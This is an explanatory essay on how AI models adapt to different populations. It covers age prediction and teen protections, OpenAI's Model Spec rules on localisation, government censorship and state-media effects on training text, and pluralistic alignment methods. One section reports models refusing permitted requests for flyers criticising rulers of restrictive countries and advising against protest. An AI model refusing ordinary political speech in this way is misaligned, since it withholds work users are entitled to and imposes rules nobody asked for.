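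A cutoff at 18 will misclassify some people on both sides, since a careful 17-year-old may judge risks better than a reckless 19-year-old. The case for one is that an assistant can't test each user's maturity, and a mistake about self-harm may be irreversible. Too much protection also has drawbacks. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) quotes Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, who argued that teenagers without a safe space would turn to "a less safe model experience".

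### The cost of guessing a user's age

To apply these protections, OpenAI also tries to identify teenagers who haven't given their real age. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that considers a user's stated age, how long the account has existed, when the person is active and how they use the product over time. The current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user discusses. When the prediction is uncertain, the user gets the more protective experience. An adult's account can therefore move into ChatGPT for Teens, the version OpenAI launched in August 2026, even if the adult gave a date of birth when signing up.

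An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a minor may have to prove his age by sending a live selfie or government ID to Persona, an outside company. OpenAI doesn't receive the images, and Persona deletes them within seven days. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from adults who resented having to give more personal data to correct the company's mistake. OpenAI acknowledged a "privacy compromise for adults" but considered it worthwhile, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*. The compromise is harder to accept for someone who fears his government could learn which AI account is his.

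The Decoder reported in March 2026 that the system had also classed about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million underage users a week, that would be 12 million people. If the system classed 5% of ChatGPT's 900 million or so adult users as minors, the teen version would contain 88 million teenagers and 45 million adults, so about a third of its users would be there by mistake. A stricter threshold would put more teenagers in the teen version, but also more adults.

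ChatGPT may not switch to its teen version when a user says in conversation that they are a teenager. In a test from October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that accounts registered to adults never switched, even after testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. Staying in the adult version disregards good evidence, because few adults have a reason to claim to be 13. An assistant can more safely believe that claim than a claim to be 18, which a teenager who wants fewer restrictions has a reason to make.

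Correct identification isn't enough either. The institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, found that after the launch, ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the times it should have directed a teenager in a mental health crisis to help.

### Older users

There is far less evidence about what older people want from an assistant. None of the InstructGPT contractors who answered OpenAI's survey was over 64. In Wang, Keedy and colleagues' study, only about seven lay participants (4.7%) were 55 or older. Age did not significantly predict the lay participants' ratings, but seven people are too few to draw much from. If five of the seven preferred the model's answers, the true share among older users could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 96%.

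In PACT, which tests conflicts between custom and preference, age shifted models' choices by only 1%, but this result describes the models, not older people. Wang, Keedy and colleagues also cite research in which older people engaged more with mental health chatbots that combined text with other media or ran inside messaging apps. This is useful to designers, but it doesn't show whether older users want gentler advice or more warnings.

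If a company guesses that a user is 75, the argument from development doesn't justify shielding her the way the company shields teenagers, because she is an adult with decades of experience making her own decisions. Some older people lose the ability to judge risks, as some younger adults do, but a company can't identify them by age.

### Defaults, evidence and the floor

An assistant should be more reluctant to change a default when there is good evidence behind it. It should not drop a well-founded dosage limit because a ward habitually ignores it, though it can drop the advice to consult a pharmacist once it has reason to think that a nurse is asking. For teenagers, a protective default makes sense on the dangers that OpenAI lists, and the ordinary default is enough for homework. Older adults should get the same default as other adults until someone shows that older adults want a different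 one. The assistant's habits about how to address a boss have the weakest support, since they come from annotators with no special knowledge of the user's office, so a sentence from the user should be enough to change them.

The evidence an assistant needs should depend on how much harm a false claim could do, and to whom. The worker in Japan needs no credentials to describe his boss, but the assistant needs better evidence that a user is a nurse before it leaves out anything that protects her patient.

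Professional status can change which facts an answer must spell out, but it doesn't reduce the minimum protection owed to patients or loan applicants. Youth raises that minimum, because a child can't waive some protections that an adult can. Belonging to a culture does neither. If the daughter whose parent opposes her marriage were 15 instead of an adult, the parent would have more authority over where she goes at night, and an assistant could help enforce a curfew. But the assistant would have even stronger reason to refuse to help the parent marry her to someone of the right faith, however normal the community considered it.

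## What do developers let countries and customers change?

A hospital, a school system or a government can change an assistant only as far as its developer allows. OpenAI sets its limits in its Model Spec. The October 2025 version sorts instructions into five levels of authority, and OpenAI largely kept those levels in its 2026 rewrite.

| Level | Who can override it | Example from the 2025 Spec |
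|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, unless OpenAI rewrites the Spec | Refusing to help with violence |
| System | OpenAI | Refusing to write erotica |
| Developer | Operators | Adding a disclaimer to medical advice |
| User | Users, by explicit instruction | Keeping an objective point of view |
| Guideline | Users, even by implication | Being willing to discuss any topic |

Anyone who can override one level can also override the levels below it. OpenAI puts medical disclaimers at the developer level, so a hospital that builds its own assistant can remove them, but the nurse can't remove them by asking ChatGPT to be terse.

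The Spec gives operators a lot of freedom. In one example, an operator tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the approved answer argues against the policy as if this were the model's own view. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. By the same logic, a congregation could build an assistant that advises parents according to its own teaching on mixed marriages. It couldn't have the assistant help a parent threaten their child's fiancé, because that would break a root rule.

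Without such instructions, the model should take an objective point of view. On factual questions, it follows the evidence. On moral questions, it describes the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side. The exception is that it should plainly say that violations of fundamental human rights, such as slavery, are wrong. A parent who asks whether mixed marriages are wrong should therefore get an account of several views.

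### What localisation can change

OpenAI also has "red-line principles" for every deployment. It promises not to let anyone use its models for persecution, mass surveillance or manipulation, or to erode participation in civic processes. It makes further promises for products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT, including that localisation may override guidelines but no higher-ranking rules, except to comply with the law.

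A local version may change an answer's tone but not its balance of facts, because the objective point of view ranks above a guideline. In its February 2026 statement on localisation, OpenAI adds that if the law requires an omission, the answer must tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. OpenAI will also identify anything it adds. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) repeats OpenAI's promise never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in products like ChatGPT. System messages outrank the objective point of view, so without that promise OpenAI could slant its answers for one country and still follow its own ranking.

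The exception for legal compliance gives governments more influence over the substance of ChatGPT's answers than their people have. If most people in a country would rather not read about a massacre, localisation can only soften ChatGPT's tone, but if their government makes the subject illegal, ChatGPT can leave out the facts as long as it tells the user it has done so. This notice helps users who doubt the official version, because they learn that they should look elsewhere. But a government could ban the notice as well, and OpenAI would then have to break the law, break its promise or leave the country.

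The approved answer about Tiananmen Square illustrates the principle that no topic is off limits, but that principle ranks only as a guideline, so localisation may override it. An account that leaves out the killings would still break the user-level rules on honesty and objectivity, though it is less clear that an open refusal to discuss 1989 would.

OpenAI's Estonian pilot appears to fall outside some of these promises. It adds local curricula and teaching methods to ChatGPT Edu, a version for educational institutions. The Spec encourages administrators of organisations' subscriptions to follow the consumer principles but doesn't require it, because the principles may not make sense in every setting. Schools have good reasons to restrict an assistant, such as having a maths tutor withhold the solution. OpenAI adds that users can always turn to its consumer products. An Estonian student could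 therefore check a history answer in ordinary ChatGPT, but students couldn't do this if their government blocked the consumer version.

Developers can also withdraw any of these promises. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record four updates to the Spec between September 2025 and August 2026, before the October rewrite.

### Less specific rules elsewhere

Anthropic has said less about how Claude should differ between populations. In July 2026, it reported that Claude expresses somewhat different values in different languages and acknowledged that its constitution doesn't specify how those values should vary by language.

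The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, covered models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board found it unclear what principles AI companies apply when a country's law conflicts with international human rights standards. Google, Meta and the others tell their users not to break local laws, but these terms cover only users' conduct, so a user in Riyadh can't learn from them what the assistant will leave out.

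Meta's researchers helped create the five-country dataset that Zhang and colleagues released. The dataset could help a company learn what people in those countries prefer, but not decide what their governments may change.

### What the public changed

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey about the company's defaults, with about 1,000 participants in 19 countries. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree about the ideal answer, ranked four answers to each prompt and explained the ranking. OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Spec, which participants hadn't read, and compared the model's rankings with the participants'.

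People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and they disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. If OpenAI measured agreement by how often people and the model ranked two answers in the same order, random rankings would agree half the time.

The agreement is weaker support for the Spec than it appears. OpenAI notes that GPT-5 Thinking had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the rules. The model might have picked popular answers even without the rules. Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec would show how much of the agreement comes from the Spec.

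The survey is also a poor guide to any unfamiliar population. Participants had to read English, although they could explain their choices in their own language. About a third lived in the United States, leaving an average of about 37 people from each of the other countries. OpenAI focused on preferences that the whole group shared because it wanted to improve one set of defaults for everyone. If Kenyans had consistently wanted something different from everyone else, this method would have tended to miss it.

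Researchers and a reasoning model turned the rankings and explanations into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. The company did not check the final proposals with the participants. Two summaries of the announcement, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), agree on the main results:

- **Adopted:** a clarification that the model may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic and whichever politician or party it concerns.
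- **Rejected:** political content tailored to particular people or groups. Many participants wanted it, but OpenAI considered the risk of large-scale political targeting too high.
- **Deferred:** erotica for consenting adults, which a large share of participants supported. OpenAI wanted to do more research and product work first.

Less than two months later, the company said it would allow erotica for adults after all (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). In the Spec it published later that month, the company still instructed the model not to write any.

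In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence but had no authority. Giving them no authority is defensible for political targeting, because someone ranking individual answers has little reason to consider how a million tailored messages would affect an election. It also means OpenAI can't cite the survey as a mandate. The company lists legitimacy among the survey's limitations, since people may find it hard to interpret a process with so many automated steps. OpenAI later reused the survey's prompts for CoVal, a collection of people's ratings of written criteria for good answers.

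### Who speaks for a country?

OpenAI calls its localisation programme OpenAI for Countries, but it describes negotiating with governments and institutions. An elected Estonian government has a good claim to decide what Estonian schools teach, but a much weaker one to decide how an adult should talk to his boss. A government that doesn't hold free elections can't even claim that its voters chose its history curriculum.

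A country can also build its own assistant. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up Humain, which launched Humain Chat in 2025. It runs on an Arabic-first model and is meant to suit Arabic speakers and Islamic culture. A national developer can easily hire local annotators, so people who know the country's customs can shape the assistant's defaults on family or hospitality. But the developer must also follow the local government's laws, and the government sometimes owns it. A Saudi user might want advice that takes her family's expectations seriously and still want a frank answer about the crown prince.

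*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes Chinese regulations that require AI companies to restrict politically sensitive content. It distinguishes censorship that the government compels from biases that models pick up from a society's writing. A company can reduce those biases with better data or training, but it can't lawfully remove restrictions that the government requires.

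Democratic governments also take an interest in what models say about politics. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy against companies that secretly train models to give "ideologically motivated distortions" in response to factual questions. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls the premise speculative and contrasts it with the Oversight Board's evidence of a real problem. The Commission's aim resembles OpenAI's promise of objectivity, but enforcing the policy would require officials to decide which answers are distorted.

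### Refusing to criticise rulers

The Board asked ten models for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. On average, they refused 14% of these requests when the country had permissive speech laws and 34% when it had restrictive ones. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) lists Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States as permissive, and Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey as restrictive. Claude, for example, wrote pamphlets against Donald Trump and King Charles but not against the Thai king or China's leader.

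The requests were in English and came from Australia, which has none of the restrictive laws in question. Gemini 3 Pro nevertheless cited Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which forbid insulting the monarchy. Some refusals cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, although the same models criticised Trump and Charles. The Oversight Board warns that such explanations are not reliable evidence of why a model refused. It could not determine whether the cause was the training data, later training, deliberate restrictions or a combination of these.

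When the models gave opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments than restrictive ones, so they were not simply sympathetic to restrictive governments. They were also more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive countries, often because of the danger to the protester. That concern is reasonable, because someone in Bangkok could go to prison for a flyer, and a model may not know whether the user is there or in Brisbane. But the model could explain the legal risk and then write the flyer, which would leave the decision to the person taking the risk.

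The study used only a few prompts, and companies have since released newer models, so the exact percentages may not describe current products. The direction of the result is still troubling, because a reluctance learned in training carries over into the products built on the model, including those whose makers are unaware of the reluctance. A social network, by contrast, can hide a post in one country and leave it visible elsewhere. OpenAI's clarified rule on political content should permit a flyer against any leader, so a refusal of this kind by one of its models would be a failure to follow the Spec rather than localisation.

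The Board wants companies to publish how they respond to government demands and to tell users when a legal restriction has affected an answer, naming the country and the restriction. Meta has given its social media users similar notices about removed posts since 2024. AI companies could give such notices only for restrictions they know about.

The Board judges models by international human rights law, and a critic could object that this also imposes an outside standard. But Thailand, Cambodia and Turkey have accepted the main treaty on political speech, so their own governments agreed to this standard. China has signed the treaty but not ratified it, and Saudi Arabia has done neither.

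### State media in the training text

A government can influence a model without demanding anything of its developer. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) uses six connected studies, most of them about China, to trace one way this happens.

Researchers searched CulturaX, an open collection of training text, and found passages matching Chinese state-coordinated media in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents. That was 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Commercial models could also complete distinctive phrases from this media 3–10% of the time, which suggests that their training data contained it.

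To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers then gave Llama 2, an open model, additional training on state-coordinated articles and asked it about Chinese politics. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons (no effect would give about 50%). Some of the change carried over into other languages, especially those with similar writing systems.

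Commercial models show the pattern that this mechanism predicts. Nine annotators compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English without knowing which language each answer came from, and rated the Chinese one more favourable to China's institutions and leaders 75.3% of the time. For example, ABC News reports that when researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy, it replied in English that China is not generally considered one, but in Chinese that this depends on the definition of democracy.

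Finally, the researchers compared 37 countries that each have one dominant language. Where the press was less free, models' answers favoured the government more in the local language than in English, but there was little difference where the press was free. This result is a correlation, and the Llama experiment used an old, fairly small model, so the case for a causal link rests on the six studies together. ABC News reports that the researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots, so the effect may be a by-product of controlling the press.

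The more favourable answer may be the more accurate one, because English-language writing about China could be too critical. But the facts are the same in both languages, so at least one of the answers must get the balance wrong. OpenAI's rule against changing the balance of facts covers deliberate localisation. Here the balance shifts just because a user writes in Chinese, even if that user is in Malaysia or Germany. To find such shifts, a developer has to ask its model the same questions in many languages and compare the answers.

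### Telling a norm from a restriction

A local norm and a legal restriction can forbid the same thing. Many Thais revere their king and would find a flyer insulting him offensive, and Thai law also punishes the insult. The law makes the norm hard to measure, because people who could go to prison for one answer may not give it to a pollster. Similarly, if a company hires people in Bangkok to compare answers about the monarchy, they may choose the respectful one out of conviction or caution, and the reward model learns the same preference either way. Their choices are therefore much better evidence of local norms on topics where no answer is punished, such as how to correct a boss, than on the monarchy.

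An assistant usually doesn't need to work out which it is dealing with. Someone who asks for a flyer against the king has already rejected the norm, and an assistant that refuses because of the norm is imposing it on them. If a user instead asks how to talk about the king with her Thai in-laws, she needs to know the norm, and the assistant should explain it and mention the law as well.

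## What do pluralistic alignment methods offer for a group absent from the data?

An assistant whose developer allows it to adapt to a population still needs to learn what that population wants. Researchers have developed several methods for making one model serve people who disagree, but they designed most of them for people who had already supplied judgments. A method's usefulness to an unfamiliar population depends on how much it needs to learn from that population and what the model defaults to without that information.

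### Three aims

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things a developer might mean by calling a model pluralistic. Suppose the office worker in Japan asks how to correct his boss. In a survey of offices like his (the numbers are invented), 60% of people would raise the error in private, 30% would go through a senior colleague, and 10% would speak up in the meeting.

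- Overton pluralism means presenting all the reasonable answers. It takes its name from the "Overton window", the range of policies that the public considers acceptable at a given time. The assistant would describe all three approaches and the risks of each.
- Steerable pluralism means faithfully adopting a perspective that someone specifies. If the worker asks for the advice his colleagues would give, the assistant recommends a private word. If he asks for the advice of someone who prizes plain speaking, it drafts the direct statement.
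- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as the population would. Over 1,000 such conversations, the assistant would recommend a private word about 600 times, a senior colleague 300 times and speaking up 100 times.

A random mix of answers would be of little use to any one worker, and Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism mainly for simulating a population, for example to test a survey. The share of workers who favor each answer could still help him, since an assistant with that data could tell him that most of his colleagues would speak to the boss in private.

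Steering suits users who know which perspective they want, but the model needs information about what that perspective implies. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a broad label such as a nationality can reduce the people it covers to a stereotype. Weller and Barkett apply the same aim to organisations, and argue that a faithful model must adopt the policy behind an organisation's decisions, not just imitate them.

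An Overton answer requires less from the user, but somebody has to decide which views are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. They also say that developers may add restrictions, such as safety. One way to apply the definition is to poll people and keep the answers that reach a minimum level of support.

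The result depends on whom the developer polls. If only 2% of office workers worldwide would go through a senior colleague, a worldwide cutoff of 5% removes an option that 30% of the worker's colleagues favour. A cutoff based on Japanese offices would keep it, but someone would have to survey those offices. A low cutoff also risks false balance, in which a fringe view appears as strong as a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, though they note that this was difficult for models in 2024.

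### Whose judgments define success?

In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of research up to October 2026, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) add a second question to the three aims: whose judgments should a developer compare the model with? These could be the judgments of a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup defined by a trait such as age or religion. A model can match one group's judgments but not another's.

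They illustrate this with two groups of equal size. In one, 80% of people choose option A, and in the other, 20% do. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still correctly predicts that 50% of people overall will choose A, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points. A developer who checked only the total would find no error.

The survey identified 29 studies that stated both an aim and a real population to compare the model with. Some studies had more than one combination of aim and population, making 38 combinations in all. Eighteen concerned distributional pluralism, 16 steerable pluralism and four Overton pluralism, all four with a general population. None of the studies tested whether a model lists the views that people in a particular country or subgroup consider reasonable, which is what the worker in Japan would need from an Overton answer. Wu and Bodhwani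 caution that these counts describe only the studies they found.

### Learning one user's preferences

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, made the reward model's score depend on the user as well as on the answer. Their method has three steps:

1. An encoder reads several comparisons by one person and condenses them into z, a short list of numbers that represents the person's tastes. It estimates a range of likely values for z, because a few choices leave a lot of uncertainty.
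2. A reward model scores each answer using both the text and z.
3. The developer trains the assistant to produce answers that score well for whatever z it receives.

Training the encoder and reward model maximises

average over users of [log-probability of the user's choices, given z] − β × (divergence of the estimated z from a standard bell curve).

The first part rewards accurate predictions of what each person chose. The second discourages the encoder from inferring too much from a few choices. The system does not require the user's nationality or age.

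Poddar and colleagues tested the reward model on simulated users. In one dataset, one type of user always preferred the more helpful answer and the other the more honest one, and the researchers kept only pairs of answers on which the two types disagreed. An ordinary reward model built on GPT-2 predicted 50% of the choices correctly, no better than chance, while the new method predicted 75%. With four types of user, the figures were 53% and 61%. They trained a complete system only for simulated robots, where choosing the most informative questions halved the number a user had to answer.

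A new user has to compare between two and eight pairs of answers from a fixed set. The method still beat the ordinary reward model when the researchers reversed a quarter of these comparisons at random. When they reversed half, the comparisons carried no information about the user, and the method did only as well as that model. A population that supplies no comparisons therefore gets roughly the pooled default.

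A few comparisons may not be enough for a population whose preferences are new to the system. The encoder learns which differences between people matter from the users in its training data. If those users differed only in how much detail they liked, training did not reward the encoder for tracking indirectness. It could encode the Japanese worker's choice of a short, tentative message as a preference for brevity, and the assistant could then give him a short, blunt one next time.

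Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the method can also fail without any obvious sign. The reward model may learn to predict choices fairly well from the text alone and ignore z, which then becomes the same for every user. This happened in every setting they tried on a dataset with four types of simulated user, and the personalised model predicted about 57% of choices correctly, the same as the ordinary one. Kim and Kim consider this failure more likely when each user has supplied few comparisons, which is usually the case for people from a newly reached population.

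The remedy pairs each user with an imaginary user who makes the opposite choices. Training pushes the encoder to give the two users opposite values of z, which it can do only by using their choices. This raised accuracy to about 62%. Reversing all of a user's choices can also test a finished system. If the scores don't change, the company's supposedly personalised system is giving that user the pooled default.

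A list of numbers is also hard for a user to correct. Wu and Bodhwani describe later methods that summarise a person's judgments as a readable "value profile". If the profile wrongly described the worker as valuing harmony above frankness, he could see the mistake and correct it.

### Learning a group from a few examples

In 2023 Siyan Zhao and colleagues proposed a similar approach for groups, called Group Preference Optimization. They add a small module to a language model, without changing the model itself, and train the module on survey answers from several groups. The module learns to use some of a group's answers to predict the rest. Given a few questions and answers from a new group, it then predicts what that group would choose on other questions.

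This comes closer to what an unfamiliar population needs, because the model is trained to adapt to one group after another. But as Poddar and colleagues point out, the method predicts choices between fixed answers to a question and does not score long replies like an assistant's. SPICA, a 2025 system that Wu and Bodhwani describe, instead retrieves examples of a group's preferences and places them in the prompt for the model to use while writing.

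Without any examples, a module of this kind can only predict what its training groups had in common. The examples also need to be relevant, since five answers about trade policy would be little help in working out how to address a boss. If 20 people represent a country, roughly PRISM's average, a view that half the country holds could easily appear in anywhere from 28% to 72% of their answers. A module that treated such figures as exact would predict differences between countries that don't exist. Wu and Bodhwani recommend including questions on which groups agree, because a model that predicts disagreement on those questions is producing stereotypes.

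### Protecting the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, addresses the way pooling lets a large group outvote a small one. It sorts annotators into groups according to their choices and trains a reward model for each group. It then trains a single assistant to maximise

the lowest, over all groups u, of [average reward for group u − β × (divergence from the reference model)].

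As in ordinary preference training, β and the reference model keep the assistant close to its earlier behaviour. But here the assistant can improve its score only by doing better for whichever group is currently worst off.

Suppose that two groups score three ways of correcting a boss out of 10, again with invented numbers.

| Approach | Group A (70% of annotators) | Group B (30%) | Weighted average | Lowest score |
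|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speak up in the meeting | 10 | 0 | 7.0 | 0 |
| Raise it in private | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |
| Go through a senior colleague | 1 | 9 | 3.4 | 1 |

Speaking up in the meeting scores highest on average, but group B considers it the worst option. MaxMin instead selects the private conversation, which both groups find acceptable.

Suppose that a third group supplied no comparisons and would give the private conversation 1 out of 10. The calculated lowest score is still 6, because the calculation covers only groups in the data. The rule therefore protects a small group only if it appears in the data, and a company could sincerely say that it had looked after the worst-off users while serving some users missing from the data much worse.

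Even with the absent group included, the rule could identify the wrong group as worst off, because it compares scores between groups and the preference comparisons behind those scores don't record how strongly each group feels. If one group's scores happen to range from 0 to 10 and another's from 0 to 2, the second will usually look worst off. Poddar and colleagues addressed a related problem by replacing each raw score with the probability that the user would prefer the answer to others. This is in effect a Borda count for one user, and it puts everyone on a scale from 0 to 1.

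### Consulting models of communities

Modular Pluralism, a 2024 system by Shangbin Feng and colleagues, gives each community a small language model of its own, trained on text from that community. When a question arrives, the community models write comments, and a larger model uses them in a way that depends on the aim. For an Overton answer, it summarises all the comments. For a steerable answer, it relies on the comment that best fits the requested perspective. For a distributional answer, the system averages the community models' predictions:

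probability of an answer = sum over communities of (community's weight × probability its model gives the answer).

The weights might be each community's share of the population. Equal weights are riskier, because splitting one community's model into two would double that community's influence even if its members' views stayed the same.

A developer can add a new population without retraining the main model, which is an advantage when the population is unfamiliar. But the new model needs text, and people who write a lot of public text may not be typical of their community. If a developer trained a model of the daughter's congregation on its sermons and newsletters, the model would mostly reflect the clergy's views on marrying outside the faith, and the daughter's view might not appear at all.

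Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, objects more generally that the system assumes each community model represents its community well, which is a strong assumption and hard to test. If a community has no model, no choice of weights can include it. The main model may still mention that community from its general knowledge, but it then relies on outsiders' descriptions, as it would without the system.

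### Rewarding an answer for covering more views

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, dispense with the separate community models and train a single small model to give several perspectives. Their data pairs everyday situations with lists of relevant perspectives. The model writes several answers to each situation, each containing a list of views and a readable summary. A second program compares the meaning of the listed views with the reference list and matches them one to one, so that two paraphrases can't both earn credit for the same view. Training then favours the answers with the highest reward, which has three parts:

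- Coverage, worth up to 1.5 points, is the share of the reference views that the answer includes.
- Uniqueness, worth up to 0.3 points, is the share of the listed views that differ from one another.
- Format, worth up to 0.2 points, depends on whether the answer follows the required layout.

After training, Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, scored 47 out of 100 for how well its answers expressed the reference views, compared with 27 when the researchers simply asked it for multiple perspectives. GPT-5.4, a far larger model, scored 39 when asked, and a version of Modular Pluralism also scored 39. On a separate benchmark of social and political questions, GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than the trained model, so part of the gain may have been specific to the original kind of data.

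Without the uniqueness reward, a smaller model's answers kept growing during training as it listed more views, many of them repetitive. The extra length did not improve coverage, which was 53.9 on the easiest test questions without the reward and 54.6 with it. Models that were only prompted for several perspectives also wrote substantially longer answers than the trained models but covered fewer of the reference views. Readers and annotators could easily mistake a long answer with many headings for a balanced one.

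Wu and Bodhwani distinguish *coverage*, the share of people's views that an answer includes, from *validity*, the share of the views in an answer that people hold. Suppose an assistant tells the worker in Japan that he could raise the error in private, speak up in the meeting, or threaten to resign. The first two suggestions match two of the three approaches in the survey, and the third matches none, so coverage and validity are both two-thirds. Fu and colleagues reward coverage but do not separately penalize invalid views, so a model loses little by adding a view that nobody holds, as long as it differs from the others.

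An unfamiliar population's views can be missing from the reference list. A language model wrote the original perspectives and people reviewed them, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the data may favour the values of majority groups. If nobody thought to include going through a senior colleague, the trained model gets no credit for suggesting it. Human reviewers can remove a bad entry more easily than they can notice a missing one, especially if they have never worked in such an office. Adding the missing view would require asking people who have worked in one.

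### Turning public votes into principles

The methods above learn from choices or from text. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues instead asked members of the public what an AI model should do, then trained a model on the principles the participants agreed on. The project was a collaboration between Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation.

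The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements. Each person voted on at least 30 statements before adding any, and the group cast 38,252 votes in all. After removing duplicates, nonsense and statements that training could not implement, the researchers had 275 statements left.

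They then selected statements using a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into opinion groups based on how they voted, and the score for a statement is

the product, over all opinion groups, of the probability that a member of the group agrees with it.

If 95% of one group and 90% of another agree with a statement, its score is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. A statement that one group unanimously rejects scores zero, however popular it is elsewhere. The researchers kept statements that scored about 0.72 or higher, a cutoff chosen so that the result would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's own constitution. They merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same.

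About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public's version emphasized objectivity and accessibility more, including accessibility for people with disabilities. The two models did equally well on tests of mathematics and language, but the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. It was also more likely to answer controversial factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer.

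The model trained on Americans' principles gave answers to political survey questions that were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans' opinions than those of the model trained on Anthropic's principles, and this held for every part of the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the first model refusing such questions more often, because the public had asked for impartiality. How people want an assistant to behave can differ from what they think themselves, so fitting a model to opinion surveys may not produce the behavior they want.

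Like MaxMin, the consensus score does not account for a population absent from the sample. If the sample in the example above had included a third group with only 50% agreement, the score would have dropped from 0.855 to 0.43 and the statement would have failed. Even a group in the sample may be too small to count separately. A community that made up 0.3% of the sample would contribute three people, and the software found only two opinion groups among all the participants.

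The researchers also screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. But such people are probably common in populations that assistants have only begun to reach. Huang and colleagues say their sample is not globally representative. For communities with little exposure to AI, they recommend teaching participants more about it first, allowing more time for deliberation, and adapting the process to local language and customs.

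### From known answers to new questions

Nobody can survey a population about everything it will ask, so a useful method has to generalize from surveyed questions to new ones. Jo tested this for distributional pluralism, using 1,506 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. For each question in the training set, a small Llama model learned to give each option a probability equal to the share of people who chose it.

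Jo measured the remaining error as how far the model's probability would have to move along the scale of options to match the public's answers. The average distance on new questions fell from 0.22 before training to 0.13 after, almost as low as the 0.12 on the questions in the training set. Simply making the model less certain of every answer reduced it to 0.17, so a good part of the original error came from overconfidence, and the rest of the improvement required learning something about people's opinions.

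In another experiment, Jo trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on seven others. Training on almost any topic helped with almost every other, and the gains were largest between related topics, such as from politics or COVID-19 to trust in institutions. A developer might therefore learn a lot about a population from a limited set of questions, if some are on topics close to the ones that matter. But answers about trust in government may still be a poor guide to how people would correct a boss.

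Training on the opinion surveys made the model do worse on most subjects in a test of general knowledge. Jo trained another copy on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, in which 100 people respond to prompts such as "name something people read". Its general knowledge improved, but it cut off about a third of its stories early and consistently told jokes without a punchline. The model had only about a billion parameters, so a larger one might not lose these abilities. But a company that adapts a model to a new country's opinions would need to check that it hasn't made the assistant less capable for users there.

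All the survey answers came from Americans, so Jo's results concern new questions and topics, not new groups. A model could get better at predicting Americans' answers while getting worse at predicting Jordanians'. In 2025, Yong Cao and colleagues tested prediction for new groups more directly by training models on national results from global surveys and testing them on countries left out of the training. These models predicted those countries' answers better than models without the training, but still made large errors, particularly on new questions. A country missing from the survey data can still appear in the text that a model first learned from, so the model may have some information about it. The model could also have learned outsiders' stereotypes from that text, and only answers from people who live in the country can show whether its predictions reflect accurate information or stereotypes.

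## How can appropriate deference be tested?

To test an assistant's deference, a tester first needs a standard for when the assistant ought to adapt. Many studies use a country's average survey answers, largely because the data already exist. But if half the people in an office like blunt criticism and half prefer hints, a moderately direct message matches the office's average and suits neither half. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) examines a related trade-off between matching a culture's answers in the World Values Survey and preserving the diversity within that culture. A tester also can't tell from an average whether a particular user wants to follow it, whether the facts are right, or whether someone outside the conversation will get hurt.

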